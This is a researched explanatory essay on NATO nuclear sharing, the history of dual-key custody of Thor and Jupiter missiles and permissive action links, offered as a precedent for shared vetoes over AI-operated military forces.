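# Dual-key nuclear sharing as a precedent for joint control of AI-operated forces

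## What is nuclear sharing, and who holds which key?

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which one country keeps aircraft and crews ready to deliver another country's nuclear weapons in wartime. The United States and several of its European allies in NATO have worked this way since the late 1950s. Today about a hundred American nuclear bombs sit in underground vaults at European air bases, roughly half of them for Belgian, Dutch, German or Italian aircraft to carry. Before one of those bombs can be used as planned, the American president has to make it available and the allied government has to send a plane.

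Dual-key control is an arrangement in which a weapon or force can be used only if two separate authorities each act or consent. A keyholder is a government, office or person whose consent the arrangement requires. NATO has had shared control of this kind for more than sixty years, so it is an obvious precedent for considering whether allies, or branches of one government, could hold vetoes over military forces that AI systems operate. The common account, in which the host country and the weapons' owner each hold a veto, fits some of the bombs in Europe much better than others.

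In peacetime, the United States gives its allies neither the nuclear weapons nor the authority to launch them. Many people believe otherwise, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*.

### One bomb at Kleine Brogel

Kleine Brogel is a Belgian air base near the Dutch border. Kristensen and colleagues, who track nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated in 2023 that it held 10 to 15 American B61 bombs. Eleven of its aircraft shelters each have a vault that can be raised from the concrete floor and can hold four bombs.

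The United States owns the bombs and has custody of them, meaning it physically possesses and guards them. NATO (2026) calls American control and custody of the weapons in Europe "absolute". At Kleine Brogel, the US Air Force's 701st Munitions Support Squadron secures and maintains the bombs and would pass them to the Belgian air force if ordered to. Each bomb also contains a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents arming without the right code, and the Americans hold the codes.

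Release is the American president's authorization to unlock a weapon and, if an ally is to deliver it, to hand it over to that ally. NATO itself owns no nuclear weapons and cannot release any, though all its members except France discuss nuclear policy in its Nuclear Planning Group (NPG).

Belgium supplies the pilots and the aircraft for the bombs at Kleine Brogel. The aircraft are F-16s certified to carry both conventional and nuclear weapons, known as dual-capable aircraft. The exact procedure is secret, but in outline the president orders release, the American squadron unlocks the bomb and transfers it, and a Belgian pilot takes off with it on Belgian orders. A stockpile agreement between the two governments covers the storage, custody, security and release of the bombs. A subordinate technical agreement between the two armed services, code-named Pine Cone, contains the detailed instructions.

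Military planners distinguish two kinds of control over a weapon. Positive control is the ability to make it available for use when ordered. Negative control is the ability to prevent its use, or veto it. The United States has negative control over every bomb at Kleine Brogel. The bombs are locked and stored in a vault Belgium doesn't control, so Belgium cannot use them unless the United States releases them. Belgium has negative control over its own F-16s and their pilots, but it has no positive control over the bombs and cannot initiate their use.

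Vetoes also differ in their source. A formal veto is a right to refuse under an agreement or law. A practical veto is the ability to prevent use by withholding something the weapon needs, such as aircraft, crews or airspace. Belgium has a practical veto over the Belgian mission because it can keep its planes on the ground regardless of any agreement or law. Whether a host also has a formal veto depends on its agreements with the United States.

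Even Belgium's practical veto covers only delivery by Belgian aircraft. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that the current bomb, the B61-12, is also assigned to American B-2 bombers and F-15, F-16 and F-35 fighters, as well as to other certified allied aircraft. Kleine Brogel has a new parking area for the C-17, the only transport plane that the US Air Force authorizes to move its nuclear weapons. If Belgium refused to fly, the United States could try to remove the bombs and use them from somewhere else. Belgium might obstruct the removal, but it would then be relying on its control of the base and the airspace rather than on its pilots.

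### Two governments or two people

Dual-key control is different from the two-person rule, though the two are easily confused because both require two people for one weapon. The two-person rule is an internal safeguard that forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step in using one by themselves. Two qualified people must be present, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects against an officer who has lost his mind or misread an order.

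The two-person rule does not constrain a leader who commands both people. Both members of an American missile crew serve in the same air force and answer to the same president, and they have a duty to carry out a valid order together. Dual-key control differs because the second person follows a different authority's orders. Two American airmen at a vault in Kleine Brogel satisfy the two-person rule but give Belgium no control over the weapons. The Belgian pilot does, because he takes his orders from the Belgian government. So a requirement for two human approvals, in a nuclear force or any other, is not dual-key control if one authority can command or replace both approvers.

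### The present deployment

The governments involved do not publish how many bombs there are, so researchers work from satellite images, budget documents and conversations with officials. Kristensen and Korda put the total in January 2026 at 100 to 120 bombs, at six or seven bases in five or six countries. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye are certain, and the United Kingdom is a possible sixth. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of about 100. Figures from outside this group of researchers vary more. The German broadcaster DW mentions about 20 bombs in Germany, compared with 10 to 15 in the 2023 count.

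The split between bombs for allied aircraft and bombs for American aircraft matters more than the total in determining who holds a key. In the most recent base-by-base breakdown, from 2023, that split is almost exactly even. An estimated 40 to 60 bombs were for the host countries' own aircraft, with 10 to 15 at each of four bases: Kleine Brogel in Belgium, Volkel in the Netherlands, Büchel in Germany and Ghedi in Italy. Another 40 to 60 were for American aircraft, half at Aviano in Italy and half at Incirlik in Türkiye. Italy therefore hosts bombs for both Italian and American aircraft, and its pilots have a role only at Ghedi.

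Incirlik is unusual because Türkiye does not let the United States station combat aircraft there permanently. In a crisis, American planes would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or the Americans would have to ship the bombs elsewhere first. Sources disagree about Türkiye's own role. The 2023 count listed it, with Greece, as contributing aircraft in reserve. The analyst who writes as walberque (2026) says in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* that Türkiye left the mission in 1995, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) treat it only as a host for weapons.

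Britain plans to rejoin the arrangement. In June 2025 its government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters from the United States and join NATO's nuclear mission with them. The aircraft are due to fly from RAF Marham in Norfolk and take up the role in the early 2030s, giving the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. Britain has its own nuclear missiles on submarines, but the bombs for these aircraft would be American, and Britain would hold the same key to them as Belgium does.

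RAF Lakenheath, also in England, is a separate case because its squadrons are American. Sources disagree on whether it already has bombs. The Aviationist (2026), an aviation news site, says they are "almost certainly" back after a withdrawal in 2008, and walberque dates their return to July 2023. But later in 2023, Kristensen and colleagues described the base as undergoing renovation so that it could store bombs if NATO chose, and Kristensen and Korda say only that bombs were "possibly" there as of January 2026. If the bombs are there, more than half of the total is now meant for delivery by American aircraft, unless the Americans moved them from Aviano or Incirlik.

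### The talks on expansion

On 2 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was discussing with its allies whether to place nuclear weapons in more European countries, partly to reassure them as American conventional forces shrink. According to *The Aviationist*'s summary, Poland and the three Baltic states were interested. None of them has vaults for the bombs, and *The Aviationist* expects any deployment to take many years.

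walberque thinks the headline oversold the story. The article itself conceded that the talks might change nothing, and one of its sources said that no agreement on new hosts was close. A new host would need two further agreements with Washington, one of which has to go before Congress. It would be far simpler to certify more allied aircraft, including those of countries that store no bombs. By walberque's rough count the four allies that now fly the mission, together with Britain, will have 213 F-35As once deliveries are complete, and certifying every allied F-35A would bring the number to between 600 and 650.

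This reading seems more plausible, given how heavily the article qualified its claim. Some people do advocate adding new hosts, however. In *Flexible Response 2.0*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters and Keay (2026) call for 100 to 150 more American weapons in Europe, potentially in Poland and Finland. Polish officials have spoken in favour of hosting, and Finland and Sweden have signalled that they might accept American weapons in wartime.

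Adding a host country would give that country some control over the bombs on its soil. Certifying aircraft from more allies would increase the number of governments that could agree to deliver the bombs. Each refusal would then matter less, because a US president turned down by one ally could ask another.

### Who can start, and who can stop

| Group | Bases or countries | Who can start use | Who can stop use |
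|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs that the host delivers | Kleine Brogel, Volkel, Büchel, Ghedi | The US president and the host government, only together | Either of them, as long as the host's aircraft are the means of delivery |
| Bombs on allied soil that the United States delivers | Aviano, Incirlik, perhaps Lakenheath | The US president | The US president; the host only by closing the base or its airspace |
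| Allies that host no bombs | Poland, Denmark, the Czech Republic and others | None of these allies | None of these allies, though they can object in the NPG or keep supporting aircraft at home |

Only the first row is dual-key control in the full sense. In the second, the host has a practical veto at best, and that veto is weak if the aircraft and bombs are already together on the runway, as they could be at Aviano. The host's veto is stronger at Incirlik because the aircraft have to come in from outside.

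Besides attending meetings, some allies in the third row have agreed to support nuclear strikes with conventional aircraft. As of 2023, these were the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Poland and two countries that Kristensen and colleagues could not identify. Finland and Sweden sent aircraft in that role to NATO's annual nuclear exercise in October 2025. If allies withdrew this support, a strike could be riskier for the crews who fly it, but the president could still order one.

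### Why AI-operated forces raise the question

An order to use military force normally passes through many people, any of whom can refuse to carry it out, though few have a right to. A soldier who refuses a lawful order can expect punishment, and even a duty to refuse unlawful orders is not a general veto over policy. Still, if enough soldiers and crews refuse, the operation stops, so a leader considering something they would find criminal has to take that into account. Nuclear sharing depends on the same fact, since Belgium's power over the use of the bombs at Kleine Brogel rests mainly on pilots who obey Belgium. In an AI-operated force, AI systems carry out most of the movement, targeting or weapons release that soldiers would otherwise do. If those systems execute any order with the right credentials, the check that soldiers provided disappears without anyone having decided to abolish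 it, unless the designers build in another.

Nuclear forces have not reached that point, as far as outsiders can tell. Kristensen and Korda describe a working assumption that AI in nuclear command systems mainly does support work, such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators, and has no role in launch authority or targeting. They add that secrecy makes this uncertain. Aircraft may reach that point sooner. The US Air Force says its new B-21 bomber will be able to fly without a crew, though that need not mean AI will fly it. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the American bomber force, said he wanted people aboard for nuclear missions: "I like the man in the loop; the pilot, the woman in the loop", as Kristensen and colleagues quote him. That was one commander's preference, and an American pilot in an American bomber belongs to a single chain of command anyway.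 An ally that wanted a key to an uncrewed force would have to control some other part that the force could not operate without.

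## How did the first dual-key weapons work, and what did they prevent?

The Thor missile had two physical keys, one for a British officer and one for an American. The United States supplied 60 Thors to Britain, which had them all in place by April 1960, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) controlled everything except the warheads. This made Britain's veto almost impossible to override, while the American veto depended on one officer and a lock without a code. American control was weaker still on the continent, where allied aircraft stood ready for take-off with American bombs already loaded by the end of 1960. At some bases, only one American sentry guarded against an unauthorized flight.

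### The bargain over Thor

Thor was a liquid-fuelled missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and President Dwight Eisenhower agreed in principle to base it in Britain when they met in Bermuda in March 1957. The Americans had proposed to man the sites, but according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the British government disliked this because of political pressure at home. RAF crews operated the missiles instead, and the Americans kept control of the warheads, as American atomic energy law (the McMahon Act) required. The United States paid the dollar costs and Britain set aside £10 million to build the sites.

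The keys came out of the same political pressure. The Labour opposition was attacking the government over how little it knew about, or controlled, American nuclear operations on British soil. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) quotes a British request for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. In January 1958 negotiators drafted a technical agreement that for the first time set out a procedure with a key for each side. The two governments signed the final agreement on 22 February 1958, and it required a joint decision for any launch. The word "appear" suggests that ministers wanted something to show the public, but Britain got a real veto, formally through the agreement and practically through its crews and its key.

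### Fifteen minutes to launch

The Thors stood in groups of three at four main bases (Driffield, Hemswell, Feltwell and North Luffenham) and at four satellite stations around each. An order to fire would have come down two channels at once. The American channel led from Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, through its 7th Air Division in Britain to the squadrons. The British channel led from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command.

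A Thor launch control officer, whom Twigge and Scott cite, divided the 15-minute launch into five phases:

1. The crew checks the equipment and targeting data and starts the countdown.
2. The shelter slides back, the missile rises upright and the crew enters the targeting data.
3. The crew fuels the missile and rechecks the target data and the valves.
4. The missile switches to its internal power source, and the crew tops up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
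5. Authenticated launch codes arrive, the officers turn their keys and the engine starts.

The crew could pause launch preparations with the missile upright but unfuelled, eight minutes from launch, or fuelled, two minutes from launch.

The RAF officer's key started the launch sequence and the American officer's key armed the warhead. If the British officer acted alone, the missile might launch, but its warhead would be unarmed. The American officer could arm the warhead alone but could not launch the missile.

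The keys controlled the firing of the missiles but not their preparation for launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command had 59 of the 60 Thors made ready to launch at 15 minutes' notice. He apparently did so without consulting the Americans, though their 7th Air Division would certainly have noticed.

### Why the warheads went onto the missiles

Under the first plan, the Americans would have stored the warheads centrally and brought them out only as a crisis developed. This would have given the United States a strong veto, since the RAF couldn't fire a warhead that was in an American store. But making Thor operational would have taken 57 hours with the warheads at Lakenheath and 24 hours with them at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if they were already on the missiles.

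British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so a Thor without its warhead would have been nearly worthless. The RAF wanted the warheads fitted. US Senator Stuart Symington, after a briefing on the delay in fitting them, threatened to raise it in Congress. The British government hesitated, partly because lightning might strike an armed missile, but the decision to go ahead came in May 1960.

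A memorandum to the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, argued that once the warhead was part of a missile that another country operated, the only real American control was possession of one of the firing keys. The ally had the other key and could claim exclusive custody by the same reasoning. The Pentagon had earlier assured Congress that it would keep the warheads apart from the missiles.

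The American key was not a reliable safeguard. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the slot for the American key. The US Air Force and the Douglas company then began correcting the fault in every missile. Another launch officer remembered that working out how to get round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find faults and not to exploit them.

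Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm their missiles without American consent in a crisis, though they found no sign that any crew considered it. They think it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in a launch. Britain's veto was therefore stronger than America's. Majnemer points out in *A Nuclear Veto* that Britain came close to having positive control over the Thors, which no ally has over the American bombs in Europe today.

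### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The Jupiter was a missile of the same class. The United States deployed 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey. It had agreed to joint national control with Britain, but it put the Jupiters under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. A firing order would have come from his headquarters, SHAPE.

The most detailed description of the sites is in a secret memorandum, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), by a State Department official who joined a survey of ten allied nuclear installations that April. At each launch position, three Jupiters stood upright and aimed, with warheads attached, ready to fire within 15 minutes. Allied soldiers controlled the gate and patrolled around the missiles. Normally one American air policeman walked inside the fence to keep the three warheads in view. He was not a guard and could use his weapon only to protect himself.

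An American officer in the launch van wore three keys, one for each missile. Each key opened a lock that allowed the crew to fuel the missile and prepare it for firing. The key that fired the missile was in a safe. Censors have blacked out who had the combination, but it was evidently the allied officer, who was to take the key out only on an authenticated order from SHAPE. The American key therefore came into play before fuelling, much earlier than on Thor. This gave the American officer more time to refuse, but no better means of enforcing his refusal. The observer judged that a determined person could get at the electrical circuit and launch the missile once the American was "out of the way". Replacing the key with a combination lock, which the Pentagon was considering, would only have delayed this.

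The Americans also couldn't easily take the warheads back. Allied crews operated the machinery that lowered the missiles, so the Americans needed their help to reach the warheads. Even with enough cargo aircraft, a full evacuation would have taken 45 hours. The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic".

The Americans did have two cruder ways to stop a launch. They could shoot a hole in the missile to drain its fuel, or wreck the launch equipment with a grenade. They also controlled the aim. Specialists at SHAPE calculated the targets, and the observer doubted that anyone at the sites could reprogram a missile, so rebels who captured a Jupiter in a civil war would probably have had no use for it. This restraint didn't apply to aircraft, whose pilots could fly wherever they chose.

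### Bombs already on the aircraft

The same survey party visited a German air base where F-84 fighter-bombers carried American Mk 7 bombs. Two of the aircraft stood in a fenced alert area, ready to leave within 15 minutes, and the number was due to rise to four in July. German personnel decided who could enter. The survey party itself needed permission from the German base commander's superiors and received it only the day before the visit.

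Inside the fence, one American officer sat in a hut with the communications equipment, and one American custodian with a pistol stood by each aircraft. A German guard with a machine pistol was close to him. The American's orders allowed him to fire only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. With the aircraft on its pad, the bomb needed no more work on the ground, and the pilot would finish arming it in the air.

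A circle painted around each aircraft marked where the two-person rule applied, but it did nothing to prevent a take-off. The rule's designers had meant two Americans to watch each other. At the German base, the German guard had become the American's partner and watched him. The guard was not there to stop his own air force, so the arrangement resembled dual-key control only in putting people from two governments beside the bomb.

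The observer concluded that the Air Force's arrangements were better at keeping allies from learning about the weapons than from using them. When crews moved a bomb from one aircraft to another, seven German guards surrounded the area and faced away while an American made a small adjustment to the weapon behind a screen.

The US Army's sites show that stricter custody was possible. Allied units also used the Army's Honest John rockets and eight-inch howitzers, but the warheads stayed in storage compounds where Americans controlled access. The American custodians were authorized to use force. The Army's plans also called for them to withhold a plug, without which the warhead could not fire, until the release order arrived. To take a warhead before its release, an ally would have had to attack American soldiers. The drawback was that the weapons could not be ready in 15 minutes.

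By contrast, the observer found that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons loaded on aircraft and missiles whenever they thought it necessary, and that Washington had no effective plan to prevent this. He worried less about a mad pilot than about an ally who might disagree with the United States over what to do in a serious crisis with the Soviet Union, and deliberately seize or use the weapons.

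### The inspection of 1960 and Harold Agnew's sentry

Congress had heard much the same thing from its own members more than a year earlier. In November and December 1960 five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear programme, toured more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Scientists from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore helped them prepare their report.

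Representative Chet Holifield, who led the group, sent the group's report to President John F. Kennedy on 15 February 1961, less than a month after Kennedy took office. In his covering letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use, accidental detonation and problems at the Jupiter bases. He also complained that the Defense Department had not given the committee the information the law required. The five members wanted a review of NATO's role and suggested ways to make the weapons safer, but they did not propose bringing them home. Holifield later reminded General Lyman Lemnitzer at a committee session that these suggestions included electronic devices, the idea behind the coded lock.

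Harold Agnew of Los Alamos was one of the committee's two consultants on such devices. He had worked with Enrico Fermi on the first nuclear reactor, had photographed the Hiroshima bombing from an accompanying plane, and later directed Los Alamos (Garwin 2015, *Harold M. Agnew*). The best-known story about the tour comes from him. In the version in the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Agnew saw German fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons and asked the young American on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out and began to take off without authorization. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot the bombs.

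Agnew told this story years afterwards, and the details vary. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* quotes his phrase "token custodial arrangement" and says he was science adviser to NATO's supreme commander at the time. The National Security Archive describes him as a senior Los Alamos staff member, which fits better with the committee's description of him as its consultant. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, written after a speech by Agnew, does not specify whether the aircraft was German or Turkish, and says that "the exact details are hazy".

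The main point does not depend on Agnew's memory, because the State Department observer saw one armed American beside each loaded German aircraft in April 1962. The orders the observer recorded gave a custodian no authority to follow Agnew's advice.

Those sentries were still in place some sixteen months after the congressional tour. The government had withheld further deliveries of weapons for allied forces since January 1961 while it studied custody. By 1 May 1962, the date of the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), Kennedy had decided to resume deliveries.

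### Did Eisenhower intend this?

Some historians, of whom Marc Trachtenberg is the best known, think the weak custody was deliberate. In his account, Eisenhower wanted Western Europe to be able to defend itself without a large American army, and thought the Europeans would need effective control of nuclear weapons to do so. In that case, American custody was mostly a legal formality.

The most direct evidence comes from memoranda of the time, which record Eisenhower's wish to give the allies control of the weapons "to all intents and purposes" while the United States kept "titular possession only". He said something similar in public. The Joint Committee held a closed session with government officials on 2 February 1960, and a New York newspaper reported on it the next morning. According to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, this led the president to discuss custody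 and the transfer of weapons to allies that same day. Eisenhower told reporters that the United States should not deny its allies what its potential enemy already had.

His administration had also asked Congress for more freedom to share weapons. At a hearing in January 1958, General Herbert Loper described a plan under which allies would have bombs and missiles loaded and ready except for the nuclear component, which the Americans would keep until the president authorized its transfer. Congress granted only part of the authority that the administration wanted. By 1962 the nuclear components were on the alert aircraft anyway. The State Department observer remarked that the government seemed to be going further than it had proposed to Congress, and that Congress had refused the authority for even that proposal.

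But much of this can be explained without any plan to hand over control. Thor's warheads were put on the missiles because the alternative took a day or more, and some of the pressure to do so came from an American senator. Loper gave Congress a practical reason for letting allies hold the non-nuclear parts: custody would then require fewer American troops. The Americans also kept the Jupiter keys and the targeting calculations, among other things, which they might have given up if possession was meant to be purely nominal. Eisenhower's remarks may show what he would have liked the law to permit rather than what he had ordered at the bases. The arrangements also lasted well into the term of a president who had read Holifield's warning.

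The State Department observer wanted tighter control but saw some diplomatic value in the dual-key system, and suggested taking allied foreign and defence ministers to the air bases. The ministers would see how little they needed to worry about whether they could order their units into action, and might stop asking for "even more exotic arrangements".

Trachtenberg seems right about what Eisenhower wanted. There is less evidence that Eisenhower decided how any particular base should be guarded, and the demand for a 15-minute response would explain most of what the inspectors saw. The two explanations are compatible, because a president who saw little harm in allied control had little reason to accept slower weapons in exchange for stricter custody.

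Whatever the intention, official descriptions of who controlled the weapons were unreliable. In about 1960 the United States told the Soviet Union that its custody of the Jupiter warheads was "exclusive", although the Justice Department had at first called it "joint". In August 1961 State and Defense Department lawyers defended the whole system partly on the ground that Americans controlled access to the weapons, which was not true at the alert sites. In 1960 members of Congress, whom the Defense Department had not kept properly informed, had to visit the bases to find this out.

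### Holding a key and keeping it

A key protects its holder only if he can stop others from taking or bypassing it. The American officer in a Jupiter van could refuse to turn his key, and an allied crew that respected the procedure would have had to stop. This gave some protection against misunderstandings and against a crew that acted on its own but was unwilling to attack an American. An allied government that decided to launch could have tried to seize the key with soldiers who already controlled the gate and outnumbered the Americans inside. No ally is known to have tried, but that is evidence more of the allies' restraint than of the strength of the locks.

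Britain's veto over Thor was much harder to override than the American one because Britain supplied the trained crews who fueled and launched the missiles, as well as holding a key. An ally could overpower an American custodian in a minute or two, but replacing a whole British squadron against the host's wishes would have amounted to a small invasion. Written agreements did not change this imbalance. Italy's 1962 consent agreement, for example, required the Americans to ask before using weapons stored there, but it gave the American custodian no extra protection against the Italians.

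The State Department observer wanted the Air Force's custodians to become genuine guards, and he wanted each aircraft to have a device, under exclusive American control, that would prevent it from taking off. He also suggested that allies exchange guards so that no country's forces would be guarding the weapons against themselves. German soldiers, for instance, could serve at another country's site. He considered the guards and the take-off device a minimum until coded locks arrived. A coded lock would stop an ally even after it had overpowered the custodian, as long as the code was kept somewhere else.

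## What did coded locks change?

Coded locks made the American key much harder to steal. The lock was inside the bomb and the code was kept at a distant headquarters, so an ally that overpowered the custodian could no longer use the weapon. The allies kept their own key, because host governments could still refuse to send their aircraft and crews.

### Kennedy's decision of June 1962

The idea of coded locks reached the White House from Congress and the weapons laboratories through Holifield's report of February 1961. Seven weeks later, on 6 April, Kennedy's government issued a memorandum on protecting NATO's weapons in Europe against unauthorized use (number 36 in the *NSAM List*, an index of the president's national security action memoranda). The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered the development of a "permissive link", a combination lock whose code the custodians would receive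 only when they were authorized to fire. In the spring of 1962, Kennedy agreed to resume deliveries of weapons for allied forces. One of his conditions was that locks for the Jupiters, and then for other weapons, get top priority.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then reviewed what the available equipment could do. He reported on 29 May, and eight days later Kennedy attached the report to National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). In the memorandum, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces.

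Wiesner thought a lock might serve any of four purposes, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Existing safeguards gave some protection against a deranged individual, and Wiesner expected the locks to make that protection "probably decisive". He was also sure that they would deter troops from using the weapons without authority. He left the legal question out of his review. No lock then available could make a seized weapon useless, because nobody had yet developed a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock.

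He gave Kennedy five options, with estimates from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons:

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Installation complete | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
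| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus American forces' weapons in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| 5 | Option 4, plus American forces' weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth. Locks for every allied weapon would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of the money was for weapons that Americans would deliver. Distrust of allies therefore can't be the whole explanation. An American captain with an unlocked bomb could start a war as easily as a German captain could, and Wiesner's third purpose covered both. There may also have been a diplomatic reason, since allies would have found it awkward to object to locks that the Americans were putting on their own weapons. Kennedy told McNamara to consult the State Department about the political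 problems, without saying what they were.

The Jupiters were due to get locks first, but the United States withdrew them in the spring of 1963, so any locks fitted to them served for months at most. The bombs for allied aircraft mattered for much longer. On 22 March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the lock programme the government's highest priority. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials postponed a decision that August on the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report. In a memorandum of 13 November, Kennedy (1963) was still asking for a summary of the procedures for the locks.

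### Reliability and delay

Commanders want weapons that work when the order comes, but a coded lock can make a weapon fail if the lock breaks or the code does not arrive.

Some people doubted the hardware because it had barely left development and the AEC proposed to install it in a hurry. Wiesner answered that the equipment was simple and that people generally agreed by then that it would not make the weapons less reliable.

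Delivering the code was the more serious worry. Some officials already feared that NATO's headquarters and communications in Europe were too vulnerable, and that the Soviet Union could destroy the weapons there before anyone authorized their use. A lock made this worse, because a unit that lost contact with its headquarters could no longer arm its bombs and use them on its own judgement.

Wiesner replied that the unit needed an order to fire in any case. If headquarters could send a "go code", it could send the combination as well. The difficulty would depend on how the military managed the combinations. A single combination for many weapons would be quick to send, but anyone who learned it could unlock them all. Separate combinations would be safer but slower to send. The task also grew with the arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear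 weapons in Europe by 1971.

As a fallback, headquarters could give the code to any level of command, including, if necessary, the American custodian at the site. Giving it to the custodian would restore the readiness that forces had before the locks, but also much of the old weakness, because an ally that overpowered him might get the code. The strength of the American key therefore depended as much on who held the codes as on the hardware. This flexibility probably made the locks easier for commanders to accept, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the American key was in any particular crisis.

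### Inside the lock

Officials came to call the device a permissive action link. Crews can guard a locked bomb, maintain it and load it onto an aircraft, but they cannot make it produce a nuclear explosion.

Under the AEC's first plan, bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened on a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so as a stopgap the AEC proposed a mechanical combination lock covering the socket for an arming plug. Units would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range weapons such as the Honest John rocket and the eight-inch shell, in safes that could destroy their contents. The plan had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, because of its size and how close to the front it might be.

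A lock over a socket sits outside the weapon, where anyone with tools and enough time can work on it. Wiesner wanted the next generation of locks to be electronic and part of the weapon's circuitry. He recommended building one into every future weapon so that the government would always have the option of using the lock. Kristensen and colleagues describe the most modern PALs as electronic locks with 6- or 12-digit codes, microprocessors and coded switches. A mechanism disables the weapon after too many wrong entries. Bypassing a lock of this kind requires taking apart a device that was designed with tampering in mind.

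The length of the code and the limit on attempts both affect how easily a thief could guess it. A code of $n$ digits has $10^n$ possible values. If the code is random, someone who makes $k$ different guesses has a $k/10^n$ chance of finding it. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and at one guess a second a thief could try them all in less than 12 days. A machine making a thousand guesses a second would need less than 17 minutes. For a twelve-digit code, which has a trillion possible values, the same machine would need almost 32 years.

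A limit on attempts makes the speed of the machine irrelevant. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon disables itself after ten wrong entries. A thief would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of guessing a twelve-digit code. The longer code also gives more protection if part of it leaks. Someone who knew half of a six-digit code would have only a thousand possibilities left, and ten guesses would succeed one time in a hundred. Knowing half of a twelve-digit code would still leave a million possibilities. However, the limit also lets anyone who can reach the lock disable the weapon by entering wrong numbers.

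A coded lock doesn't help if everyone knows the code. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a 2004 claim by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and former Minuteman launch officer. He wrote that the code for Minuteman missiles was 00000000 for some 15 years after 1962, which was apparently an open secret, and that the locks were not properly in use until 1977. Because his account is about those missiles, it is weak evidence about bombs in Europe. If it is true, the people responsible for the missiles cared so much about avoiding delay that they made the locks worthless.

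### From the president's order to take-off

Volkel, in the Netherlands, is a typical base for bombs that the host country would deliver. Eleven of its 32 aircraft shelters have vaults for nuclear weapons. Dutch F-35s took over the nuclear role there from F-16s in June 2024.

Only the outline of the procedure is public. The likely sequence for one bomb at Volkel is as follows:

1. The president authorizes the use of the bomb. It is public that only he can do so. NATO also describes an approval by its members beforehand, but its procedure for reaching one was "deliberately vague" during the Cold War, according to Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*.
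2. The order travels to Europe. It probably goes by two routes, one through American commands to the Americans who guard the bomb and the other through NATO and Dutch commands to the Dutch air wing. This is an inference from the fact that the two groups answer to different governments, and from the two channels that existed for Thor.
3. The American custody unit, a munitions support squadron like the one at Kleine Brogel, checks that the order is genuine. The unit's duties are public. The check itself is an inference, though a safe one.
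4. The vault rises from the floor of the shelter. The vaults are public knowledge. Because they are inside the aircraft shelters, nobody has to drive a bomb across the base to reach a plane.
5. The Americans unlock the bomb. The vault system includes command and communications software that is needed to do this, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The code presumably arrives with the release order, but outsiders don't know which headquarters holds it.
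6. The squadron hands the bomb over to the Dutch. The transfer is public, but it is an inference that it comes after the unlocking. Dutch ground crews presumably load the bomb, with Americans watching until custody changes hands.
7. The Dutch government orders the pilot to take off. The need for Dutch assent is public. Who would give the order, and in what form, is not.

The Americans can stop this sequence at any step until the hand-over. After that they have little control over the bomb, since it is unlocked and in the hands of a Dutch pilot. The arrangement NATO adopted in December 1957 already put weapons under NATO control once the United States released them. The Dutch can stop the mission at any time before take-off, and perhaps later by recalling the aircraft.

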